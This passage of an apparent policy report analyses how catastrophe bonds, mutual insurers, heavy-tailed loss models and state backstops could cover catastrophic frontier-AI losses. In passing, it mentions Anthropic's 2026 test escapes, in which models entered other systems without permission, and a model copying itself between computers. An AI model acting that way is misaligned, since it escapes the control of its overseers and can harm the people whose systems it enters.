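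The largest developers would avoid outside insurers by using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent companies. If Alder pays a $100 million premium to its captive, the money stays in the group, and the group still bears any loss. This satisfies the law but gives no outsider a reason to inspect Alder's models. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and OpenAI has considered setting one up, according to Asianet Newsable. Smaller rivals would have to pay the market price for insurance.

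The narrow design would force someone outside the company to study the worst risks, but insurers could not currently provide the cover it requires. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few would offer up to a few hundred million dollars at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.5% of the limit or less. Trout does not expect insurers to provide much more than $500 million, about a quarter of the required $2 billion.

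He estimates that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, judging by the largest amounts available to airlines and nuclear operators. That is 2% of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the richest developers could pay that much themselves. For them, insurance on this scale would be valuable mainly because an insurer with money at stake would check their work.

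Trout's preferred way to fill the gap is a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. Suppose Alder and four other developers of equal size form one, and Alder causes a $2 billion loss. Each member pays $400 million. Alder avoids four-fifths of the cost of its own carelessness, but the other four have a reason to watch it because they would pay the remaining $1.6 billion. They also understand frontier models better than any ordinary insurer, and could lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear companies have done. If developers refused to cooperate, the government could make insurers share the risk in a joint pool. Trout expects a pool to cost developers more than a mutual and produce less safety research, so the threat of one might persuade them to form the mutual.

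Mutuals have the best record of any insurers in preventing losses, and even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept that specialised insurers can do it well. But five competitors who form a mutual might agree on lenient rules as easily as on strict ones. Trout sees a version of this danger in negligence law. If the industry's usual practice sets the standard of care, an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce its payouts by keeping that practice lax. Strict liability removes this advantage. Expelling a reckless member could also be difficult, because American law shields insurers from many antitrust claims but not those over boycotts.

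The policy limit also distorts which risks an insurer chooses to reduce. Suppose a mutual with a $2 billion limit has $10 million to spend on safety. It could cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion cyberattack from 2% to 1%, which would save it $20 million in expected claims. Or it could cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic from 0.2% to 0.1%. That would reduce society's expected losses by $1 billion but the mutual's expected claims by only $2 million, because its payment stops at $2 billion. The mutual would choose to reduce the cyberattack risk, although reducing the pandemic risk is worth 50 times as much to society.

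Trout answers that above a high enough limit, insurers and developers would take much the same precautions anyway. This is plausible where one safeguard prevents both small and large disasters, as secure test environments might. It is less convincing for biological misuse, which needs its own safeguards.

Compulsory insurance could also improve auditing. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises schemes in which developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them, since lenient certifiers will win more business. The White House Accord has the same weakness. An insurer facing a $2 billion claim has a much better reason than a developer to want a strict certifier.

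However, a duty to buy cover that nobody sells amounts to a ban. Trout does not want AI development to stop for lack of insurance, so the mutual or pool has to exist before the duty takes effect. It would also need capital, and five developers each paying $150 million a year would take almost three years without a claim to collect $2 billion. The narrow design could be a strong measure once it was running, but a government that enacted it tomorrow would need another way to protect the public until then.

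### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the missing capital. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers and reinsurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

Suppose Alder arranges a three-year bond of $400 million. Investors pay that sum to a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. Alder pays the investors 12% a year, or $48 million, much as it would pay a premium. If no disaster of the kind defined in the bond happens within three years, the investors get their $400 million back. If one does, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Because the investors paid in advance, the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

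The developer pays a yearly rate of c = p(1 + m), where p is the share of the money that investors expect to lose each year and m is the extra payment they demand for taking the risk, as a multiple of p. The proposal assumes that p is 2% and m is between 4 and 6, which gives a rate of 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could then support a bond of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Trout expects ordinary insurance to run out at about that amount, so bonds would at first add a layer of similar size. The proposal suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

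Supporters also value the price as a public estimate of the danger, but that estimate would be ambiguous. At a rate of 12%, investors who demand an m of 5 expect to lose 2% a year, while investors who accept an m of 2 expect to lose 4%. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, so investors with quite different beliefs about the risk could accept the same price. The price also reflects only the chance of the defined event, not how far the damage might exceed $400 million.

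The bonds might fail to sell because the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed, as the proposal suggests, but it could equally be because investors distrust the definition of the disaster or already own too many technology shares. An AI disaster would probably hit AI companies' shares just as the bondholders lost their money, whereas a hurricane barely affects the stock market. Comparing developers would be more useful. If Alder had to pay 14% and its rival Birch 10% on bonds with identical terms, the difference would indicate that investors thought Alder was more dangerous.

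A bond might also lead an AI developer to take less care, a problem that doesn't arise with hurricanes because a bond has no effect on the weather. The proposal would therefore charge careless developers more, through a surcharge based on independent safety assessments. No agreed index of developers' safety exists yet, although several organisations already test models for dangerous capabilities.

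The hardest part is defining the event that releases the money. One option is a court award against the developer, which ties payment to proven responsibility but brings back the delays and problems of proof that weaken liability.

Another option is to pay out when a measurable event occurs, such as a model gaining access to computing resources above a set amount. Payment could then be quick, as it is with cover that pays out when an earthquake passes a given magnitude. But the trigger might not match the damage. If a bond paid out whenever a model entered another organisation's systems without permission, Anthropic's test escapes in 2026 would have triggered it several times with little damage to pay for, but a novice could use a model's advice to start an epidemic without triggering it. The event would also be harder to verify than an earthquake's magnitude, which independent instruments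 measure, because much of the evidence would be in the developer's own logs and the developer would benefit from the payment.

The bond could instead pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry passed a threshold. Nobody would then have to prove which company was at fault, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused, and careful developers would share the cost of a careless developer's failures. The proposal suggests combining the methods, so that the money goes into escrow after a measurable failure and a court later decides whether to release it. That would protect the money if the developer went bankrupt during the case, but the victims would still have to wait for the verdict.

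## What do heavy-tailed losses change?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that insurers might one day cover a single developer for as much as $20 billion. That could be nearly enough or far too little, depending on how many of the disasters that cost more than $1 billion reach $20 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion.

### How much of the loss lies beyond private cover

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If X is the size of a loss and m is the smallest loss that counts as a disaster, then for any x above m

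P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

The number a, called the tail index, sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. A smaller a means a heavier tail. If m is $1 billion and a is 2, one disaster in 100 costs more than $10 billion. The share rises to one in ten if a is 1, and to one in five if a is 0.7.

The average loss is m plus the integral of this probability from m upwards. When a is greater than 1, the average is am/(a − 1), which is $2 billion for an a of 2 and $11 billion for an a of 1.1. When a is exactly 1, the integral up to a limit U is m ln(U/m). This grows by $2.3 billion with every tenfold increase in U, so the average is infinite. It is also infinite for any a below 1.

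Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster. Alder pays the first $1 billion itself, private insurers pay the rest up to $20 billion, and losses count up to $1 trillion. The expected yearly cost of the slice of loss between L and U is

0.02 × ∫ (x/m)^(−a) dx, from x = L to x = U

because somebody has to pay the dollar at x only if the loss gets that far. With an a of 1, the insurers' slice costs 0.02 × ln 20, or $60 million a year, and the slice above it costs 0.02 × ln 50, or $78 million.

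| Tail index a | Disasters that exceed $20bn | Yearly cost of the slice from $1bn to $20bn | Yearly cost of the slice from $20bn to $1tn | Share above private cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | $19m | $1m | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | $60m | $78m | 57% |
| 0.7 | 12% | $97m | $366m | 79% |

The last column gives the share of the expected loss above the first $1 billion, which Alder bears itself. If a is 2, private insurance covers nearly all of that expected loss. If a is 0.7, almost four-fifths of it falls on the state or on uncompensated victims, even though a disaster is no more likely than when a is 2.

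### Why past averages mislead

An insurer would normally estimate a from past losses. But if a is 1, the largest of ten disasters has an even chance of exceeding $15 billion, and the largest of 100 has an even chance of exceeding $145 billion, so the average loss tends to rise as the record gets longer. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009), a study of natural disasters and insurance, adds that a value between 1 and 2 is hardly better. The true average then exists, but the variance is infinite, so the historical average stays unstable however many years it covers.

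When the usual method of estimating the tail index a was applied to American property damage from natural hazards between 1960 and 2007, the results did not show whether the average loss was infinite or only the variance.

AI has no comparable record. At a 2% yearly chance, the probability of 20 years without a disaster is 67%, whatever the value of a. The first disaster would also be weak evidence about a, because most disasters are close to the minimum size even when the tail is very heavy. Half cost less than $1.4 billion if a is 2, or less than $2 billion if a is 1. A $1.3 billion accident would be about as consistent with a risk that insurers can carry as with one that could bankrupt them.

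Capital rules do not correct this. Kousky and Cooke use the European Union's standard, under which an insurer must keep its yearly chance of insolvency below 0.5%. An insurer that covered all of Alder's losses and nothing else would meet it with $2 billion of capital if a were 2 and $4 billion if a were 1. In the second case, about 70% of the expected loss lies above the $4 billion, and the public bears that part without having agreed to. The insurer has no reason to care how far a loss exceeds its capital, and its customers do not press it to, because state guarantee funds in the United States pay the claims of insolvent insurers.

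### Why pooling stops helping

Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose 1,000 businesses use Alder's model, and each independently has a 1% chance a year of making a $10 million mistake with it. An insurer that covers them all expects about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and $190 million would cover the claims in all but one year in 200. Now suppose the risk is instead a 1% chance a year of a faulty update that costs every business $10 million at once. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the actual cost in any year is either nothing or $10 billion. If the insurer signs up another 1,000 users of the same model, both its premiums and its worst loss double.

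Real risks fall between these extremes, but even a weak correlation between losses can raise premiums sharply. Kousky and Cooke consider 10,000 homes, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer has to charge about $126 per home to stay within the 0.5% limit, against an expected loss of $100. If the correlation between any two homes is 0.1, it has to charge $911. They calculate that a cautious homeowner with $20,000 would pay no more than about twice the expected loss, so the insurer could not sell coverage at $911.

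The link can be too weak to notice in any pair of customers. If each pair has correlation ρ and all the risks are about the same size, the correlation between the total claims of two separate groups of N customers is

Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.01 and 1,000 customers in each group, the correlation between the groups' total losses is 0.91. Two insurers with no customers in common would then tend to have bad years together, so a reinsurer would gain little diversification from backing both. *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence* (Cooke, Kousky and Joe, 2010) calls this amplification elementary but underappreciated. Kousky and Cooke found it in American flood insurance claims. The correlation between two random counties averaged 0.04, too low for a statistical test to detect in most pairs, but between two groups of 500 counties it was 0.71.

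Some losses are unrelated in ordinary times and coincide only when they are extreme, which statisticians call tail dependence. Wind and flood damage are often independent, but a severe hurricane causes both, and in Florida between 2002 and 2006 the worst wind and flood claims came together. Hurricane Katrina also brought heavy claims on policies that earlier catastrophes had largely spared, such as those for floating casinos and workers' injuries. An insurer can miss tail dependence if it uses the usual bell-curve model of correlated losses, which has none unless the correlation is perfect.

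Businesses that rely on the same AI model are likely to have both problems. A hospital's AI errors are usually unrelated to a bank's, but three companies supply the models behind most business use, and a flaw in one of those models could harm the hospital and the bank in the same hour. Insurers carry most of their AI risk in ordinary policies, chiefly cyber, professional and general liability, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer that assesses these three lines separately may not notice that it has covered the same risk in all of them.

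Heavy tails limit the benefit of pooling even when the risks are independent. Suppose N insurers share their losses equally, and the chance that a loss exceeds a very large amount x is proportional to x^(−a). An insurer's share exceeds x only if some loss exceeds about Nx, and any of the N risks could produce that loss. Pooling therefore multiplies the chance of a ruinous share by N × N^(−a), or N^(1−a). With 100 insurers, that chance falls to a hundredth of what it was if a is 2, stays the same if a is 1, and becomes about four times as high if a is 0.7.

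That calculation assumes losses have no upper limit. With a limit, pooling works again if the pool is big enough. Suppose each insurer has $20 billion and covers a separate risk like Alder's, with an a of 0.7 and a maximum loss of $1 trillion. An insurer on its own would face a loss it cannot pay about once in 400 years. If ten insurers share all their losses, a disaster above $200 billion would ruin all of them about once in 200 years. If 100 insurers share, even a $1 trillion disaster costs each only $10 billion.

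Everyone would gain from the pool of 100, but the first few to join would be worse off than if they had stayed out. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden show how a market can get stuck this way in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*. In their model, insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or take part in reinsurance, even though together they have enough capacity to share the risk fully. This can happen when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability. The paper suggests that a central agency might help insurers coordinate a way out.

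For frontier AI, coordination would solve only part of the problem. There are not 100 independent frontier developers whose risks could be pooled, so the pool would have to include unrelated risks such as earthquakes. A hundred insurers that all covered users of the same three models would mostly be sharing one risk.

### The dismal theorem

Heavy tails also cause trouble for cost-benefit analysis, which officials might use to decide whether a light measure is enough. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he named the dismal theorem. His example was global warming, but the theorem covers any catastrophe whose possible size nobody can limit in advance.

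Its first premise is that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, with no upper limit as their consumption approaches zero. Let C be future consumption, with today's level set at 1. An extra unit is then worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value for η, which makes the extra unit worth four times as much as today if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

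The second premise is that nobody can rule out such a fall. In the simplest version, the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with a known centre and a spread of s.

The third is that nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from n observations and a prior proportional to s^(−k), whose form does not depend on the units of measurement. More observations make a very large s less likely, but for any finite n its probability still falls only as fast as s^(−(n+k)).

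With an η of 2, the expected value of an extra unit is proportional to e^(2s²), which grows about 22,000-fold between an s of 2 and an s of 3. If n + k is 10, the probability falls only 58-fold over the same range. The value's growth outpaces the fall in probability by even more as s increases, so the average over every possible s is infinite.

Weitzman did not think that society should therefore spend everything it has. He put a floor under consumption, which makes the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite. The floor depends on how much society would give up to reduce the chance of its own destruction, which nobody knows. Under the theorem, as this amount grows, the expected value grows without limit, however much data anyone has collected. Suppose society values its survival at 100 times consumption per person, roughly in line with studies of the value of individual lives.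 The floor is then 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit at the floor is worth 10,000 times what it is worth today. If society values its survival at 1,000 times consumption per person, the floor is 0.1% and the extra unit is worth a million times what it is worth today.

Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, rejects the first premise. He argues that unbounded marginal utility makes little sense, and that any bound makes the expected value finite even if the tail is fat. A thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Suppose an extra unit of consumption can be worth at most 100 times what it is worth today, and reaches that limit when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level. A 3% chance of falling to exactly a tenth would then count three times as much as a 1% chance of falling below a tenth, no matter how far below.

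Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates the same objection with an asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's premise, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20, but real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus also argues that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat relative to people's aversion to risk. If 1/C has a Pareto tail with index a, the expected value of C^(−η) is finite whenever η is below a. To estimate a, Nordhaus looked at ten-year declines in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The estimates were between 3.7 and 4.5, well above an η of 2. For declines of more than 70%, the estimate was only 2.4, give or take 0.75, which leaves a thin margin for the losses that matter most. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia.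 The data also cannot include a disaster that struck every country at once and left nobody able to help.

The critics are right that the infinity comes from a questionable assumption about people with almost nothing. Weitzman had already said in the original article that a bound replaces the infinity with a large number that depends on the bound. In a later reply to his critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technical details.

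To judge how serious this sensitivity is, Nordhaus uses the example of an engineer writing a building code near a fault line, who can plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance from the fault stops changing, the extremes no longer matter. The same test can be applied to Alder by raising the largest loss counted from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The expected yearly cost above private cover stays at about $1 million if a is 2, but rises from $78 million to $124 million if a is 1, and from $366 million to $893 million if a is 0.7. In the last case, the result depends mainly on where the analyst stops counting.

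Nordhaus also points out that the theorem leaves out policy. A terrible outcome affects the choice between two measures only if one of them makes that outcome less likely. The risk of extinction, for example, does not make an audit that only catches billing errors more valuable.

### Are AI losses heavy-tailed at all?

Nobody has published a reliable tail index for AI losses. The best direct evidence comes from Trout and colleagues, who see signs that the tail is thickening. The worst incidents of 2022 involved chatbots that invented refund policies, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. Models' capabilities are also improving faster than their reliability.

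This shows that the worst cases are getting worse, but not necessarily that the tail is getting heavier. Far more people use AI than in 2022, and the largest of many losses is usually bigger than the largest of a few, even if the distribution stays the same. Kousky and Cooke found that natural disaster deaths per American county have a very heavy tail, but deaths per resident do not, because the highest tolls come from disasters that hit crowded places. AI losses may likewise become extreme because so many organisations depend on one model, even if no single failure is unusual.

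The way a loss grows gives some evidence of how heavy its tail is. Suppose a computer worm has done $1 billion of damage, and the damage doubles every week until someone contains it. If the chance of containment is 75% each week, a quarter of such worms survive each doubling, which gives a Pareto tail with an a of 2. A 50% chance of containment gives an a of 1, and a 38% chance gives roughly 0.7. Anything that multiplies until someone stops it tends to behave like this, including an engineered disease or a model that copies itself between computers. Corrupted customer records do not multiply, and the number of customers limits the damage.

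A government can therefore change the tail itself. Raising the weekly chance of containment from 38% to 75% would cut the share of Alder's expected loss that exceeds private cover from 79% to 5%. Kousky and Cooke similarly think that, for natural disasters, measures that thin the tail and separate the risks are probably better than insuring them. For AI, such measures might include updating a model for a few customers at a time, or keeping a hospital's backup system on a different model.

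Economic damage can multiply too. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage that wipes several trillion dollars off GDP because it sets off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover. They want a larger insurance market, so their scenario is weak evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is. But it shows how the loss to society could be many times larger than the loss an insurer would count.

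The average loss cannot be infinite, because the world has a limited amount of property and a limited number of people. The table for Alder already limits losses to $1 trillion, but a limit helps private insurers only if it is close to what they can pay. If the worst possible loss were $50 billion, the share above private cover would fall from 57% to 23% for an a of 1, and from 79% to 35% for an a of 0.7.

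The evidence gives a fairly strong reason to expect heavy tails for harms that spread by themselves, and a weaker one for failures of widely shared models. It does not support treating all AI losses as heavy-tailed. Nordhaus, writing about climate in 2010, listed "robotic enslavement" among other events that might have extreme tails, along with asteroids and financial meltdowns.

### Losses that nobody can compensate

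The Alder table treats every loss as a sum of money that someone could pay. This is reasonable for a $3 billion cyberattack and even for a $300 billion one, although the larger one would make insurers fail and the state would have to step in. If a pandemic killed a million people, governments could support the bereaved families, but no payment would bring back the dead.

Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Counting it as a $1 trillion loss values each of eight billion lives at $125. A permanent loss of control over AI systems might leave victims, but no court or insurer with the power to help them.

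An insurance premium can rise with the chance of a $10 billion accident and still not reflect the chance of extinction. An insurer that covered Alder against extinction would never have to pay a claim, so it could offer the cover for free without losing money. Buyers of a catastrophe bond would not ask for a higher return for this risk either, because they would not be alive to bear the loss. Ordinary damages also leave out the risk of extinction, and Weil's punitive damages are meant to fill that gap.

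### Which assumptions of a lightest-first rule fail

A lightest-first rule depends on failure being visible. When averages are unstable, it may not be, because the first 20 years could look the same whether a is 2 or 0.7. A government that waited for losses to prove a light measure inadequate would probably see nothing in either case, and might take that as proof that the measure worked.

For bounded and independent harms such as corrupted records, a government can reasonably start with liability or a pledge and tighten the rules after a few bad cases. This approach assumes that failure is survivable. That assumption does not hold where most of the expected loss comes from events too large for anyone to pay for, and for extinction it is false by definition.

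Shared models matter mainly because they can leave governments too little time to prepare the next measure. If failures are independent, the first few serve as a warning while most businesses are still unharmed, but a flaw in a shared model can affect all of them before anyone has drafted a response. Private insurance may also disappear just when people need it. Trout and colleagues recount that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

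Heavy tails do less to weaken the assumption that an early measure will not obstruct a later one, although the diversification trap gives some reason to doubt it. Officials might delay a public scheme to give private insurers time to build a market. In a trap, that market would not form however long they waited, and officials could see the insurers' continued absence as a reason to wait longer.

The dismal theorem is most relevant to an order of preference, in which officials forecast whether a light measure will suffice instead of waiting for it to fail. For a heavy-tailed risk, that forecast may depend mostly on the largest loss they decide to count. They should publish that maximum and show whether making it ten times as large would change their choice of measure.

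## When should the state guarantee losses, and on what terms?

Before the First World War, insurers considered excluding war losses from shipping policies, which threatened to halt sea trade. In response, the British government became what economists call an insurer of last resort by promising to pay for merchant ships the enemy sank. Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* discusses the episode because some observers use it to argue for an American government guarantee for losses from cyberattacks.

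Such a guarantee helps victims, but it also encourages the activity it covers. That suited Britain, which wanted its ships to sail. A government may be less sure that it wants every frontier model released, so the terms of a guarantee for AI matter at least as much as its size.

### The American nuclear scheme

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they could not get affordable insurance against a serious accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to carry insurance and caps what they owe the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

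The first layer is private insurance. Each site carries $500 million of cover, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. The text of the act on OpenJurist ties this layer to the maximum that private insurers will sell. After inflation, that maximum has hardly grown since 1957, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, which adds about $15 billion. Operators pay only after an accident, and the Code of Federal Regulations limits each reactor's payments to about $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take seven years of instalments. Every year, operators must show that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit. If one defaults, the commission can pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property and suspend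 its licence.

A surcharge of up to 5% brings the total to a little over $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that. After a larger accident, Congress must decide whether victims need more help, but it has not promised any particular sum. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the scheme's third layer, which makes the promise sound firmer than it is. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion, then close to $190 billion, including the clean-up of the plant.

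The state used to make a more definite promise. In 1957 it guaranteed $500 million on top of $60 million of private cover. Congress later replaced that guarantee with the shared payments, once there were enough reactors to make them worthwhile. This let the state withdraw, with reactor operators rather than insurers taking its place.

The scheme's main test was the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million, roughly half the private cover then available, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The payouts never drew on the shared layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

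### Three losses under a similar scheme for AI

CSIS describes a possible AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, and four rivals each own $10 billion. Each buys $500 million of insurance and agrees to pay up to $4 billion towards any one disaster, creating a shared pool of $20 billion. The table shows who pays if Alder's model causes the loss.

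| Loss | Alder's insurer | Alder | Four rivals together | Left to Congress or the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $0.5bn | $0.9bn | $3.6bn | 0 |
| $50bn | $0.5bn | $4bn | $16bn | $29.5bn |
| $1tn | $0.5bn | $4bn | $16bn | $979.5bn |

Victims of the $5 billion loss receive everything they are owed. They would have without the scheme too, because Alder could have paid the $4.5 billion that its insurance did not cover. The scheme cuts Alder's bill to $0.9 billion.

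Sharing helps victims more when the damage is $50 billion. They receive $20.5 billion, almost twice the $10.5 billion that Alder and its insurer could have paid alone, but Alder keeps $6 billion that it would otherwise have lost. When the damage is $1 trillion, the layers cover only 2% of it.

Spreading the cost is also harder with five developers than with 95 reactors. Each developer's maximum share is about 25 times a reactor's, and even in seven instalments it is about $570 million a year. A start-up might struggle to prove it could pay.

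CSIS also points out that a reactor accident happens in one known place, but after a fault in a shared model somebody would have to decide which of many scattered losses belonged to the same disaster. The drug company Merck spent years in court over about $1.4 billion of damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because its insurers called it an act of war. The two sides settled only in January 2024. CSIS therefore wants Congress to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and which official certifies it.

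### Terrorism, space launch and oil spills

Congress has set up other schemes for losses that private insurers would not fully cover.

| Scheme | What the state promised | What it charged | Safety rules | Did the help end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1957 | $500m above private cover | A fee based on a plant's power | Licensing from 1954 | The state's layer ended in 1982, but the liability cap runs to 2065 |
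| Space launch, 1988 | Up to $1.5bn (1989 prices) above private cover, if Congress votes the money | Nothing | Licensing from 1984 | No, Congress repeatedly extended it |
| Oil spills, 1990 | A fund that paid up to $1bn per spill | A tax of a few cents a barrel | Double hulls and response plans, in the same law | No, the fund is permanent |
| Terrorism, 2002 | 80% of insurers' losses above a deductible (at first 90%) | Nothing in advance | None for the insured | No, Congress extended it four times, most recently to 2027 |

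After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism cover again and committed the government to sharing large losses. An insurer now pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the relevant lines, plus 20% of claims above that amount. If it collects $1 billion in premiums and faces $1.2 billion in claims, it pays $400 million and the Treasury pays $800 million. The Treasury can recover money through a surcharge on business policies, but the rate is the same for careful and careless building owners.

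The guarantee brought insurers back to the market, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. Its best feature is that Congress shifted more of the risk to insurers, raising the deductible from 7% in 2003 to 20% in 2007, even though it kept renewing the programme.

For space launches, the regulator calculates the largest loss that a launch could plausibly cause, and the company must insure that amount, up to $500 million for harm to the public. The state covers losses above the insured amount up to a second limit, and the company is liable for anything beyond that. This works because engineers can estimate where the pieces of a failed rocket would land. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a model that might help a novice produce a pathogen.

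The oil spill scheme followed the *Exxon Valdez* disaster of 1989. Its fund can pay for clean-up and compensation straight away, and the government then recovers the money from the company responsible. The legal cap on an offshore operator's liability for damages, not counting clean-up, was $75 million in 2010. But a company loses the cap if it was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill that year, BP waived the cap and agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* looks briefly at the case and finds little sign of a bailout, although the companies relied on the government's emergency services and funds.

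There is little evidence that any of these guarantees improved safety. Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but the law behind the fund also introduced double hulls and heavier liability, which are more likely causes than the fund itself. In nuclear power, insurers' ratings of plants agree fairly well with those of the regulator and the industry's own safety institute. This shows that insurers can recognise a badly run plant, but it isn't evidence that their cover made plants safer.

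### What is the guarantee worth?

A guarantee contains a hidden subsidy if the state charges less than it expects to pay. So does a liability cap, because operators avoid the cost of the largest accidents. Estimates of the subsidy to nuclear power vary widely. In 1990, the economists Dubin and Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. These estimates all depend on the probability of an accident that exceeds the cap, and there have been too few serious accidents to establish it.

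For AI, the range would be even wider. In the earlier heavy-tail example, the expected yearly cost of Alder's losses above $20 billion could be anywhere from $1 million to $366 million. A government that provided the guarantee for free would not know where in that range its expected cost fell.

### Charging developers in advance

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory state programme for developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Each developer would pay a fee for every training run, and the state would cover disasters that nobody else can insure. If officials valued the harm from a disaster at $1 trillion and a run had a 0.1% chance of causing it, the fee would be $1 billion. The fee is in effect Shavell's tax on expected harm and, unlike an insurance premium, can also reflect the risk of extinction.

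The nuclear scheme never priced risk this way. The government set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power by a fixed rate, so an operator could not reduce the fee by running the plant more carefully.

Trout would estimate the chance of disaster by surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them according to a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the experts predicted.

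Suppose the experts on a panel predict that 20% of them will call a training run very dangerous, and 40% do. Each expert who gave that answer scores ln(40/20), or 0.69, and each of the others scores ln(60/80), or −0.29. (A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.) People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do, so each expert expects an honest answer to be more common than the panel predicts, and therefore to score well.

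A developer would still want to understate its own risk. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's answers when setting its own fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent experts. But a developer could then gain by exaggerating its rivals' risks, which would raise their fees. Trout sees this as a defence against collusion, because developers would find it hard to agree on low answers. Their answers about rivals might also be too high, however, and he accepts that the method needs more testing.

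The survey's questions matter as much as its scoring. Trout's sample question asks how likely a disaster is from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on that answer would reward Alder for a smaller training run but not for better safeguards, and Trout finds the same fault in the nuclear fee. The survey would have to ask about Alder's own model and precautions, and the experts would need enough access to judge them.

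Trout also wants the programme to expire, or to move more of the risk onto private companies as they become able to bear it. Judging by the terrorism scheme, scheduled increases in the private share of the risk are more dependable than an expiry date, which Congress can keep postponing.

### Making developers pay for each other

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the rest of the industry should pay before the state does. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the remainder, in proportion to how risky each was. The American state funds that pay claims against failed insurers work similarly, because the surviving insurers finance them.

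Under Friedman's main design, the responsible company pays until it has nothing left. If Alder and its four rivals count as equally risky, this design distributes the three losses differently.

| Loss | Alder's insurer | Alder | Four rivals together | Left to Congress or the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $0.5bn | $4.5bn | 0 | 0 |
| $50bn | $0.5bn | $10bn | $39.5bn | 0 |
| $1tn | $0.5bn | $10bn | $40bn | $949.5bn |

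Alder no longer saves money by sharing the smaller loss, and victims of the $50 billion loss receive full compensation. The rivals also have a strong reason to watch Alder. Friedman expects them to share safety tools and agree on audits, and suggests an antitrust exemption to remove legal doubt about such cooperation.

However, the $50 billion loss takes almost everything the five companies own. One reckless developer could ruin four careful ones. The government would then face the collapse of a whole industry instead of a single company, and might well rescue it. Capping what each rival owes would reduce this danger but reopen the gap that the proposal is meant to close.

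Friedman worries about a related case, in which the failing company is close to an important safety advance or might sell its technology to someone less scrupulous. He considers letting the other companies pay before the failing company goes bankrupt, perhaps as a loan it must repay.

He suggests measuring risk with a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. Like the nuclear fee, this formula measures size more than care, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, careless one. The proposal also depends, as Friedman says, on courts finding somebody liable.

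### Who asked for a backstop in 2026?

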